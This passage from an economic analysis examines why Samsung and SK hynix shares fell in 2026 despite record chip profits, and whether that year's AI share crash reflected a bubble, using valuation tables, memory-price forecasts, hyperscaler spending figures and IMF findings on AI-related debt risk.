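Samsung and SK hynix made even larger profits in the third quarter. SK hynix's operating profit was 83.3 trillion won, which was 8 per cent above forecasts and 80 per cent of its revenue of 104.6 trillion won, according to *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil* (Nam, 2026). Samsung's profit was 107.4 trillion won, including 106.5 trillion from chips, according to *Samsung Electronics posts record Q3 profit, revenue on surging chip demand* (Xinhua, 2026).

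The table compares the companies' combined market value with four times their latest quarterly operating profit. The market values come from Park's report of 6 November, which misprints the June figure as about 44 quadrillion won. Adding the reported loss to the November value gives a June figure of 4,174 trillion won.

| Trillion won | June peak | 6 November, morning |
|---|---|---|
| Samsung's quarterly operating profit | 89.5 | 107.4 |
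| SK hynix's quarterly operating profit | 60.5 | 83.3 |
| Both companies, four quarters at that rate | 600 | 763 |
| Joint market value | 4,174 | 1,894 |
| Market value divided by yearly profit | 7.0 | 2.5 |

The June column uses second-quarter profits, which investors did not yet know. Profits rose 27 per cent between the two columns, while market value fell 55 per cent. Both ratios would be higher if they were calculated with after-tax profit. Samsung's net income was 70 per cent of its operating profit. If that proportion is applied to both companies, they were worth about three and a half years of after-tax profit in November. Large companies are rarely that cheap unless investors expect trouble.

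The boom also showed in Korea's trade. Exports in November were $121.6 billion, 100.2 per cent more than a year earlier, and chips made up 51.8 per cent of them, Lee reported on 1 December. Chips accounted for about three quarters of the increase. South Korea's central bank has warned that the economy is becoming too dependent on chips, according to ABC News' *Samsung keeps shattering profit records as AI boom lifts chip demand* (2026).

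Falling share prices could offset a little of this growth. The bank Citi estimated that households might lose 563 trillion won on shares in the second half of the year and cut their spending by 8.4 trillion won as a result. Citi compared the effect to an interest-rate rise of 0.5 to 0.75 percentage points.

### How a share can fall while profits rise

A share's price-to-earnings ratio is its price divided by the company's yearly profit per share. The ratio is high when buyers expect profits to grow or last, and low when they expect profits to fall.

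Suppose a company earns 50 won a share and buyers expect it to do so every year. If they want a return of 10 per cent a year, they will pay 50 ÷ 0.10 = 500 won. Now suppose profit jumps to 80 won, but buyers come to believe that it will stay there for only two years and then drop to 10 won for good. The share is worth

first year: 80 ÷ 1.10 = 73 won

second year: 80 ÷ 1.10² = 66 won

all later years: (10 ÷ 0.10) ÷ 1.10² = 83 won

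| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Current yearly profit per share, won | 50 | 80 |
| Expected profit from the third year, won | 50 | 10 |
| Share price, won | 500 | about 221 |
| Price-to-earnings ratio | 10 | 2.8 |

Profit has risen by 60 per cent and the share price has fallen by 56 per cent, though nobody has made a mistake. These buyers care a great deal about news affecting the third year and beyond, but hardly at all about news of this year's profit.

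Investors were already worried about profits from 2028 onwards, which helps to explain why reassurance did not work in November. Seo Sang-young of Mirae Asset Securities argued that American data-centre rules would mostly affect new projects after 2028, so they would not soon reduce Korean chip makers' earnings (윤, 2026, *미국발 'AI 쇼크' 韓 증시 초토화⋯'검은 금요일' 코스피 5000선 붕괴*).

### Why investors expected the profits to end

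One reason was new factories. In June Samsung and SK hynix announced a plan to invest 800 trillion won in a chipmaking hub in south-western Korea. They could pay for it with little more than a year's operating profit at the third-quarter rate, if profits stay that high. Memory makers have the strongest reason to build when prices are high, but the new chips can arrive after the shortage has ended. Some of the planned capacity is still years away, however. Samsung's second factory in Taylor, Texas, should start production by 2030.

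Investors also worried about Chinese competition. ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), China's main DRAM maker, made a strong stock market debut in July and was expanding production. Kim cites reports that a state-owned Chinese company had begun to mass-produce advanced lithography machines, which print circuits on silicon. Chinese chip makers that could buy these machines at home would depend less on foreign suppliers.

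The investment bank Morgan Stanley warned of a "2028 profit cliff" in a report of 9 November. Goldman Sachs, which was less pessimistic, expected the DRAM shortage to narrow from 5.1 per cent of demand in 2027 to 1.2 per cent in 2028, as CXMT expanded and sales of phones and computers weakened. It expected the prices of ordinary DRAM and flash memory to fall by about 20 per cent each in 2028.

A fall of that size would hurt SK hynix much less than its share price suggests. Its profit would drop by a quarter, given its 80 per cent margin and assuming costs and volumes stayed the same. Both banks cut their target prices but still thought the shares were worth far more than investors were paying.

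| Won per share | Samsung Electronics | SK hynix |
|---|---|---|
| Close on 25 November | 170,700 | 1,030,000 |
| Morgan Stanley's new target | 309,000 | 1,600,000 |
| Goldman Sachs's new target | 350,000 | 2,000,000 |

The banks' forecasts alone therefore cannot justify the November prices. Investors must have expected a worse downturn than the banks did, or sold for reasons other than the companies' value. Foreigners had sold a net 55 trillion won of main-board shares since September. Analysts' targets also often lag behind falling prices.

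The third reason was doubt about data-centre orders, on which the memory makers now largely depended. In August, TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimated that memory would take 47 per cent of the large cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68 per cent in 2027, when their total capital spending would rise by half. On those figures, spending on memory would more than double, and spending on everything else would fall by about 9 per cent. The cloud companies have good reason to resist this, because memory is useful only with processors, buildings and power.

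The chip makers disagreed with the pessimists. SK hynix said in October that the shortage would probably last through 2030. Its agreements with 14 large cloud companies covered more than half of its production capacity for 2027 and 2028. It also planned to return about 100 trillion won to shareholders for 2026, roughly 11 per cent of its market value on 4 December. Payouts that large suggest its managers were confident, but SK hynix also said it wanted to close the gap between its share price and its earnings.

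### Memory prices after June

Memory prices kept rising while memory shares fell. The average contract price of a standard DRAM chip rose from $26 in September to a record $27.50 in October, according to Eastmoney, a Chinese finance portal (*10月DRAM价格再创新高*, 2026). Yicai, citing TrendForce, reports that DRAM makers' revenue rose 24.5 per cent in the third quarter to $192.6 billion (*机构：北美CSP追加订单驱动，第三季度DRAM产业营收季增24.5%*, 2026). Evertiq reports that SK hynix grew fastest of the three big producers, and that Samsung stayed first but lost market share (*DRAM revenue jumps 24.5% as cloud giants keep ordering*, 2026).

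Nearly all of the past year's growth in DRAM revenue came from higher prices. The research firm Counterpoint found that revenue was 369 per cent higher than a year earlier on shipments only about 4 per cent larger, according to TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets*, so the average price had risen about 4.5-fold. If SK hynix's third-quarter prices had been 4.5 times lower, its revenue would have been about 23 trillion won against costs of 21 trillion, and almost all its profit would have disappeared. None of these forecasters expects prices to fall that far, but the calculation shows why investors watch prices so closely.

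DRAM price increases were also getting smaller. TrendForce had expected contract prices to rise by around 60 per cent in the second quarter. For the fourth, it forecast a rise of 10 to 15 per cent for ordinary DRAM, partly because long-term contracts capped the price of nearly half of purchases and makers of phones and computers could not pay much more. EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026) gives TrendForce's forecasts for 2027 as rises of 5 to 10 per cent in the first quarter, 3 to 8 per cent in the second, and 0 to 5 per cent in each of the last two. Together, these would raise prices by 8 to 31 per cent over 2027.

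Slower price rises do not prove that demand is weakening. Han (2026) reports in *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* that the shortage was getting worse in October, and that industry sources expected supplies from the leading manufacturers to shrink by 30 to 50 per cent for two or three quarters. But TrendForce expected total shipments to keep growing. Both could be right if manufacturers were sending more chips to cloud companies with contracts and fewer to everyone else.

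### How much of the fall was Korean?

American chip shares followed a similar course but lost less. The analyst Lee Kyoung-min put the Philadelphia semiconductor index's largest fall from its peak at about 34 per cent, compared with 40 per cent for the KOSPI, 45 for Samsung and 54 for SK hynix (Lee, 2026, *KOSPI rises for 6th day to hit 5,500*). That comparison understates the difference, because the Korean figures roughly match the losses that remained on 3 December, after the rebound. From their June highs to the close of 25 November, the KOSPI fell 48 per cent, Samsung 52 and SK hynix 65.

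Other markets with many technology companies also did better than Korea's. On 20 November the main share indices of Taiwan and Japan were each 27.7 per cent below their highs for the year, and the Nasdaq was 18.1 per cent below its high.

By a rough estimate from the exchange's figures, about a quarter of the KOSPI's fall came from Samsung and SK hynix losing more than American chip companies did. The two made up 57 per cent of the main board's value at the June peak and about 46 per cent on the morning of 6 November, when they had lost 55 per cent of their value. That means the other companies had lost nearly 30 per cent, and the whole market 44 per cent. If the two chip makers had fallen by 34 per cent, like American chip shares at their worst, the market would have been down about 32 per cent.

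Some of that extra loss may have had more to do with memory chips than with Korea, because the Philadelphia index also includes chip designers and equipment makers, whose sales depend less on memory prices. The comparison also depends on how far each market had risen. On 23 June the American index was still 72 per cent above its low of 30 March, and a 34 per cent fall from that day's level would have left it about 14 per cent above the low. By late November the KOSPI had lost all its gains since the spring and was at its lowest since January.

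Much of the gap opened in July. By the 29th, the KOSPI was 38 per cent below its record, a larger fall than the American chip index had at any point in these months. Leveraged funds were near their largest size then, but Zhao's estimates suggest that they made SK hynix's daily swings much bigger without greatly changing how far it fell. In November most of the bad news came from the United States, and Korean shares did not always fall further than American ones. On Friday 20 November, for example, the KOSPI fell 5 per cent and the Philadelphia index fell 10.73 per cent. The KOSPI fell another 3.31 per cent the following Monday.

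## Did the fall show that AI spending was a bubble?

June's fall in share prices did not show that AI spending was a bubble. American technology shares reached new records by October, and the biggest data-centre companies spent more in each quarter than in the one before. Later evidence suggests that some AI shares, most clearly SpaceX, were overpriced in June, but it counts against the claim that AI itself was disappointing. Nobody can yet tell whether companies are building too many data centres, but they now rely much more on borrowed money to build them, so overbuilding would do more damage.

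### What would count as a bubble

One testable definition of a bubble is a price that no plausible future profits would justify, although many people use the word for any steep rise and fall. By this definition, a price is a bubble if it exceeds the total of the highest plausible profits, discounted for the years that buyers must wait for them. A price that only unusually high but plausible profits would justify is too high for a cautious buyer, but it is not a bubble. A fall in price proves little either way, because prices also fall when the outlook gets worse or buyers become more nervous.

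Commentators in June conflated three claims: that AI shares were overpriced, that companies were building more data centres than they could use profitably, and that AI was disappointing. Any of these can be true without the others. In the late 1990s, telecoms shares were overpriced and the companies laid far more fibre-optic cable than they could sell capacity on. Many went bankrupt, but internet use kept growing.

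### What people argued in June

The complaint about debt was mainly that companies were overbuilding. Ipek Ozkardeskaya, an analyst at the Swiss bank Swissquote, said the SpaceX bond had revived fears that big technology companies were spending too much on AI infrastructure and borrowing more to do it, RTHK reported.

Critics also worried about circular financing, in which a supplier gives a customer money that the customer then spends on the supplier's products. The supplier's sales look strong, but they depend partly on its own money. Such deals had become common since 2025, according to the International Monetary Fund's report *Global Financial Markets Confront the War in the Middle East* (April 2026).

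A much larger example emerged a month after the crash. TheStreet Pro's *Chips Take a Dive, Oil Slides, SpaceX Burns Off … a Trillion* describes reported talks in which Nvidia would guarantee up to $250 billion for chips so that OpenAI could lease a huge data-centre project in Ohio. OpenAI had about $113 billion in cash and marketable securities at the end of March, less than half that sum.

Demand can be real even when financing is circular. Carmakers lend to car buyers, and the sales are real as long as the buyers can repay. Demand for AI is real if companies such as OpenAI earn enough from customers outside these financing deals to pay for what they buy.

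Others thought too many investors had bought the same shares. Steve Sosnick of Interactive Brokers said markets that rise in a straight line tend to fall sharply at unpredictable times. The IMF had found some evidence of such crowding in seven companies linked by circular deals, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Oracle. Their shares rose by about 12 per cent on average between September and December 2025, after removing the effect of the wider market. In the IMF's model, more than half of that gain came from the shares' growing tendency to rise together.

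One argument against a bubble was the shortage of memory chips. Micron could not meet its customers' demand, which is hard to reconcile with a glut of computing equipment. Another was that AI companies' revenue was growing fast. Several analysts attributed the fall to the market's mood rather than to any change in the business. Nguyen reports in *Micron and Sandisk lead a sharp tech selloff* that Daniel Ives, then at the investment firm Wedbush, called the selling a "breather" and said the AI revolution was only in its "third inning". Daniel O'Regan of Mizuho thought the chip makers' business was still strong.

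The two sides disagreed less than they seemed to. Angelo Kourkafas of the investment firm Edward Jones saw no notable change in the prospects for AI, but he blamed the fall on concern about high share prices. James Thorne, a strategist at the Canadian firm Wellington-Altus, took a similar view in July, as Stonor reports. He said that earnings stay strong when many investors have made the same bet, but no longer impress those who bought at prices that assumed perfect results. Both accepted that shares could be too expensive while the business did well. Hardly anyone in June argued that AI did not work. Jeffrey Favuzza of Jefferies came closest, but he worried that cheap Chinese models and more economical use of AI would reduce spending, which could happen even if AI were very useful.

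### Were the shares overpriced?

American technology shares soon recovered from June's fall. The Nasdaq Composite set a record on 6 October, according to The Straits Times' *Blue tsunami wipes out US$2.5 trillion from Nasdaq* (2026). The record was about 8 per cent above the index's close on 23 June. Nvidia's market value, which had dropped below $5 trillion that day, reached about $5.7 trillion in the autumn.

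Most of those gains did not last. On 5 November, after the American midterm elections raised fears of limits on data centres, the Nasdaq fell to 11.9 per cent below its record, and Nvidia's shares were down for the year (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*). The S&P 500 closed that day at 7,354, 11 points below its close on 23 June.

Samsung Electronics and SK hynix allow a better test than these swings, because their profits are already large. At the third-quarter rate, and if they keep 70 per cent of operating profit after tax and other items, the two companies earn about 534 trillion won a year. Suppose that they earn this for four years, roughly as long as SK hynix expects the memory shortage to last, and that profits then drop to a lower level and stay there. For buyers who want a return of 10 per cent a year, the two companies would then be worth:

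| Later profit as a percentage of the third-quarter rate | Value of both companies, trillion won | |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5,340 | |
| 68 | 4,174 | Market value at the June peak |
| 50 | 3,516 | |
| 25 | 2,605 | |
| 10 | 2,057 | |
| 6 | 1,894 | Market value on 6 November |

The June price made sense if profits eventually settled at about two thirds of their record level. That is possible, so the two shares do not clearly meet the strict definition of a bubble. But Samsung would have to earn more than 15 times its operating profit of spring 2025, year after year, in an industry where shortages have usually ended in gluts. Buyers who wanted returns of 15 per cent a year because of that history would have needed lasting profits about 30 per cent above the record. People who bought in June probably paid too much, even though the companies then did better than most people expected.

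November's price had the opposite problem. It was reasonable only if profits almost disappeared after four years or fell much sooner.

SpaceX's June price is harder to defend. Carter estimates that in early December the shares were priced at almost 85 times the yearly profit implied by the company's forecast for early 2027. At the June closing high, the same calculation gives about 130 times. A buyer who wants a return of 10 per cent a year would pay only ten times profit for a company that never grows, so nearly all of SpaceX's value depended on profits it had not begun to earn.

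### Was AI itself disappointing?

AI companies' sales grew faster than most forecasters expected. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion of annual revenue by the end of 2026. By Todd's count, the two companies reached $100 billion in July, a month after the crash. These figures are annualised, so they show what the companies would earn in a year at their current rate, not what they earned over the previous 12 months.

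The technology also improved faster than expected. Todd was more optimistic than most, but he predicted that AI models would solve only 32 per cent of FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. They reached 94 per cent by September.

Sales of computing capacity show a similar pattern. Chittum (2026) reports in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* that Google Cloud's revenue more than doubled in the third quarter and that revenue at Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, rose 48 per cent. Alphabet's shares still fell almost 13 per cent after the results, the worst day in the company's history. One reason was slower growth in Google's search business, which investors feared AI might be successful enough to replace.

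Rapid sales growth does not guarantee profit. Meta told investors that its Muse models needed a great deal of computing power and would become profitable only once they were cheaper to run and brought in more revenue. An early December report that OpenAI's revenue was running below its internal target also shows how ambitious some companies' plans are.

The benefits to the wider economy are less clear. The economist Jason Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, called the signs of higher productivity from AI "debatable and not large". But the revenue figures are strong evidence that customers had not lost interest, either in June or later.

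### Were companies building too many data centres?

Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft did not slow their spending after the crash. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that they spent about $172 billion on buildings and equipment in the second quarter and $210 billion in the third, 84 per cent more than a year earlier. The table combines these figures with Microsoft's third-quarter figure from Chittum.

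| Billions of dollars | Spent in third quarter | 2026 forecast in January | In July | In October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 78.7 | 200 | 220 | 220 |
| Alphabet | 51.4 | 175–185 | 195–205 | 195–205 |
| Microsoft | 45.2 | at least 140 | 175 | 170 |
| Meta | 34.9 | 115–135 | 130–145 | 135–145 |
| Total | 210 | at least 630 | 720–745 | 720–740 |

Some of the increase between January and July may date from before the crash. Fitzgerald expects the four to spend about $1 trillion in 2027. That would bring their spending over two years to more than $1.7 trillion, although some of it goes on things other than AI, such as Amazon's warehouses. In April the IMF cited a projection of $3.4 trillion of AI investment through 2029, with hyperscalers providing 70 per cent, or about $2.4 trillion.

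The supply of computing power is growing even faster than the spending, because newer chips do more for each dollar. The research group Epoch AI (2026) estimates in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023.

Customers were still using what the companies built. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said in October that "we still have demand that exceeds supply". Sellers have an interest in saying so, but Azure's growth supports her claim. That growth does not show whether the data centres now under construction will be profitable, because many will open in a year or two and will need customers long after that.

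A rough calculation shows how much income they need. About 65 per cent of Alphabet's spending on technical infrastructure goes on servers and networking equipment, which it expects to last six years. The rest goes on data centres, which last between seven and 40 years. Suppose that the four companies spend $730 billion in 2026 in the same proportions, and that the buildings last 20 years:

servers: $475 billion ÷ 6 = $79 billion a year

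buildings: $255 billion ÷ 20 = $13 billion a year

The companies therefore have to earn $92 billion a year to replace what wears out. A 10 per cent return on the money adds $73 billion in the first year, for a total of $165 billion on a single year's building, before electricity and staff. That total is well above the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic in July, though hyperscalers have many other customers and use much of the equipment themselves.

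The result depends heavily on how long chips stay useful. The IMF estimated that hyperscalers depreciate all their property and equipment over about seven years on average, but thought that advanced chips could become obsolete sooner. If the servers last three years instead of six, the yearly requirement rises from $165 billion to about $244 billion.

Project delays are weak evidence about whether there is too much capacity. Microsoft cut its 2026 forecast by $5 billion because outside companies delivered data-centre capacity late, not because it had too few customers. The Straits Times reports that Microsoft was also tightening its oversight of some projects by Nebius, IREN and Nscale, which build capacity for it.

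The midterm elections put more projects in doubt. Analysts at UBS estimated that construction pauses could threaten about 30 per cent of the American data-centre capacity due in 2028. Ives, by then at Yorkville Ives, expected companies to drop at least a tenth of the 800 to 1,000 AI data centres planned in the United States. He now thought growth in the industry's spending would peak in 2027 instead of 2028 or 2029 (Oreskovic, 2026, *Tech stocks are suffering their biggest selloff since Covid*). Meta's president, Dina Powell McCormick, said every hyperscaler was considering whether to build abroad.

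These are forecasts about permission to build, not counts of cancelled projects. Political limits on building would hurt companies that sell chips and equipment, but could make existing data centres more valuable by keeping capacity scarce. Share prices on 5 November partly fit this reasoning. The Philadelphia semiconductor index lost 12 per cent, while Amazon and Alphabet, which already own many data centres, each lost 2.2 per cent.

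By early December, there was no good evidence that the big companies had more capacity than they could use. But the case for building more depends on revenue growing very quickly for several more years, and neither June's crash nor the results since then can show whether it will.

### How the risk from borrowing grew

Concerns about debt were more justified by autumn than in June. In April the IMF judged that hyperscalers and chip designers had paid for their investments without seriously weakening their finances. Hyperscalers had raised more than $100 billion from bonds since January 2025, but their free cash flow, the cash left from operations after capital spending, was still high. The IMF considered the risk to financial stability contained.

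That cushion has since shrunk. Fitzgerald puts the four companies' combined free cash flow at $209 billion in the year to September 2025 and $62 billion in the year to September 2026. More than half of the fall came in the latest quarter, when Alphabet, Amazon and Meta all spent more than they took in. If spending rises by another $270 billion in 2027, that $62 billion would cover less than a quarter of the increase. The companies would have to earn much more, draw on their savings or borrow. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors that "we can fund this plan".

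Hyperscalers now issue 10 per cent of the world's investment-grade bonds, up from less than 1 per cent in 2024, according to *IMF says $1.4tn in circular AI deals could deepen a market correction* (Stan, 2026), which summarises the IMF's October report on financial stability. These figures leave out some of their obligations. Meta owns only 20 per cent of two data-centre projects that will cost about $41 billion, but has agreed to rent them from 2028 and 2029. Alphabet has promised $924 billion of future purchases, nearly two years of its revenue. Such promises can keep companies spending on data centres after demand weakens, which is one way they end up with too many.

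The IMF also examined 14 circular deals made since 2023. Investors, led by hyperscalers, put about $300 billion into the shares of financially weaker AI companies, alongside $650 billion of debt. In return, they obtained promises of $1.4 trillion in future revenue. The financing equalled 68 cents for every dollar of promised sales.

If one of the weaker companies fails, an investor in such a deal can lose the value of its shares, some of the money it lent and the sales it expected, all at once. The IMF calls this "wrong-way risk". A fall in AI share prices could therefore cause real losses in the business by making it harder for those companies to raise the money they need to keep their promises.

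The greatest strain is on neoclouds, companies that rent out AI computing capacity and usually borrow heavily to build it. Shares in two of them, CoreWeave and Nebius, fell by at least half between 6 October and 5 November. Investors can buy credit default swaps to insure against a company failing to repay its debts. On 5 November, insuring $10 million of CoreWeave's debt cost about $1.27 million a year, a record. If lenders could recover 40 per cent of what they were owed after a default, that price would correspond to roughly a one-in-five chance of default each year, although part of the price pays the insurer for taking the risk.

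The hyperscalers are in a much stronger position. The IMF said in its October report that the core AI companies' profits had so far eased concern about share prices, according to 金融界's *IMF报告称，AI资产调整、主权债收益率急剧上升和网络威胁构成三大突出风险* (2026). But it listed a fall in AI-related assets among the three most prominent risks to financial stability. Investors' own borrowing could make such a fall worse. Hedge funds' total share positions and margin loans together equal about 15 per cent of the annual output of advanced economies.

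Banks could also suffer in a wider crisis. The IMF's stress test models a severe downturn, not only a fall in AI shares. In the test, banks holding 22 per cent of global banking assets ended up with too little capital to meet the rules, up from 18 per cent a year earlier. *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks* (Vamvakidis and Wu, 2026) recommends limiting how much banks can lend to AI companies and making them hold more capital against those loans.

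A slump in data-centre building might reduce American output by less than the fall in spending, because most of the money goes on imports. Furman estimates that the building has raised US output by about 0.3 per cent, or about 0.6 per cent with the effect of the stock market boom included. Countries that make the equipment would bear much of the loss, including South Korea, where chips made up more than half of exports in November.
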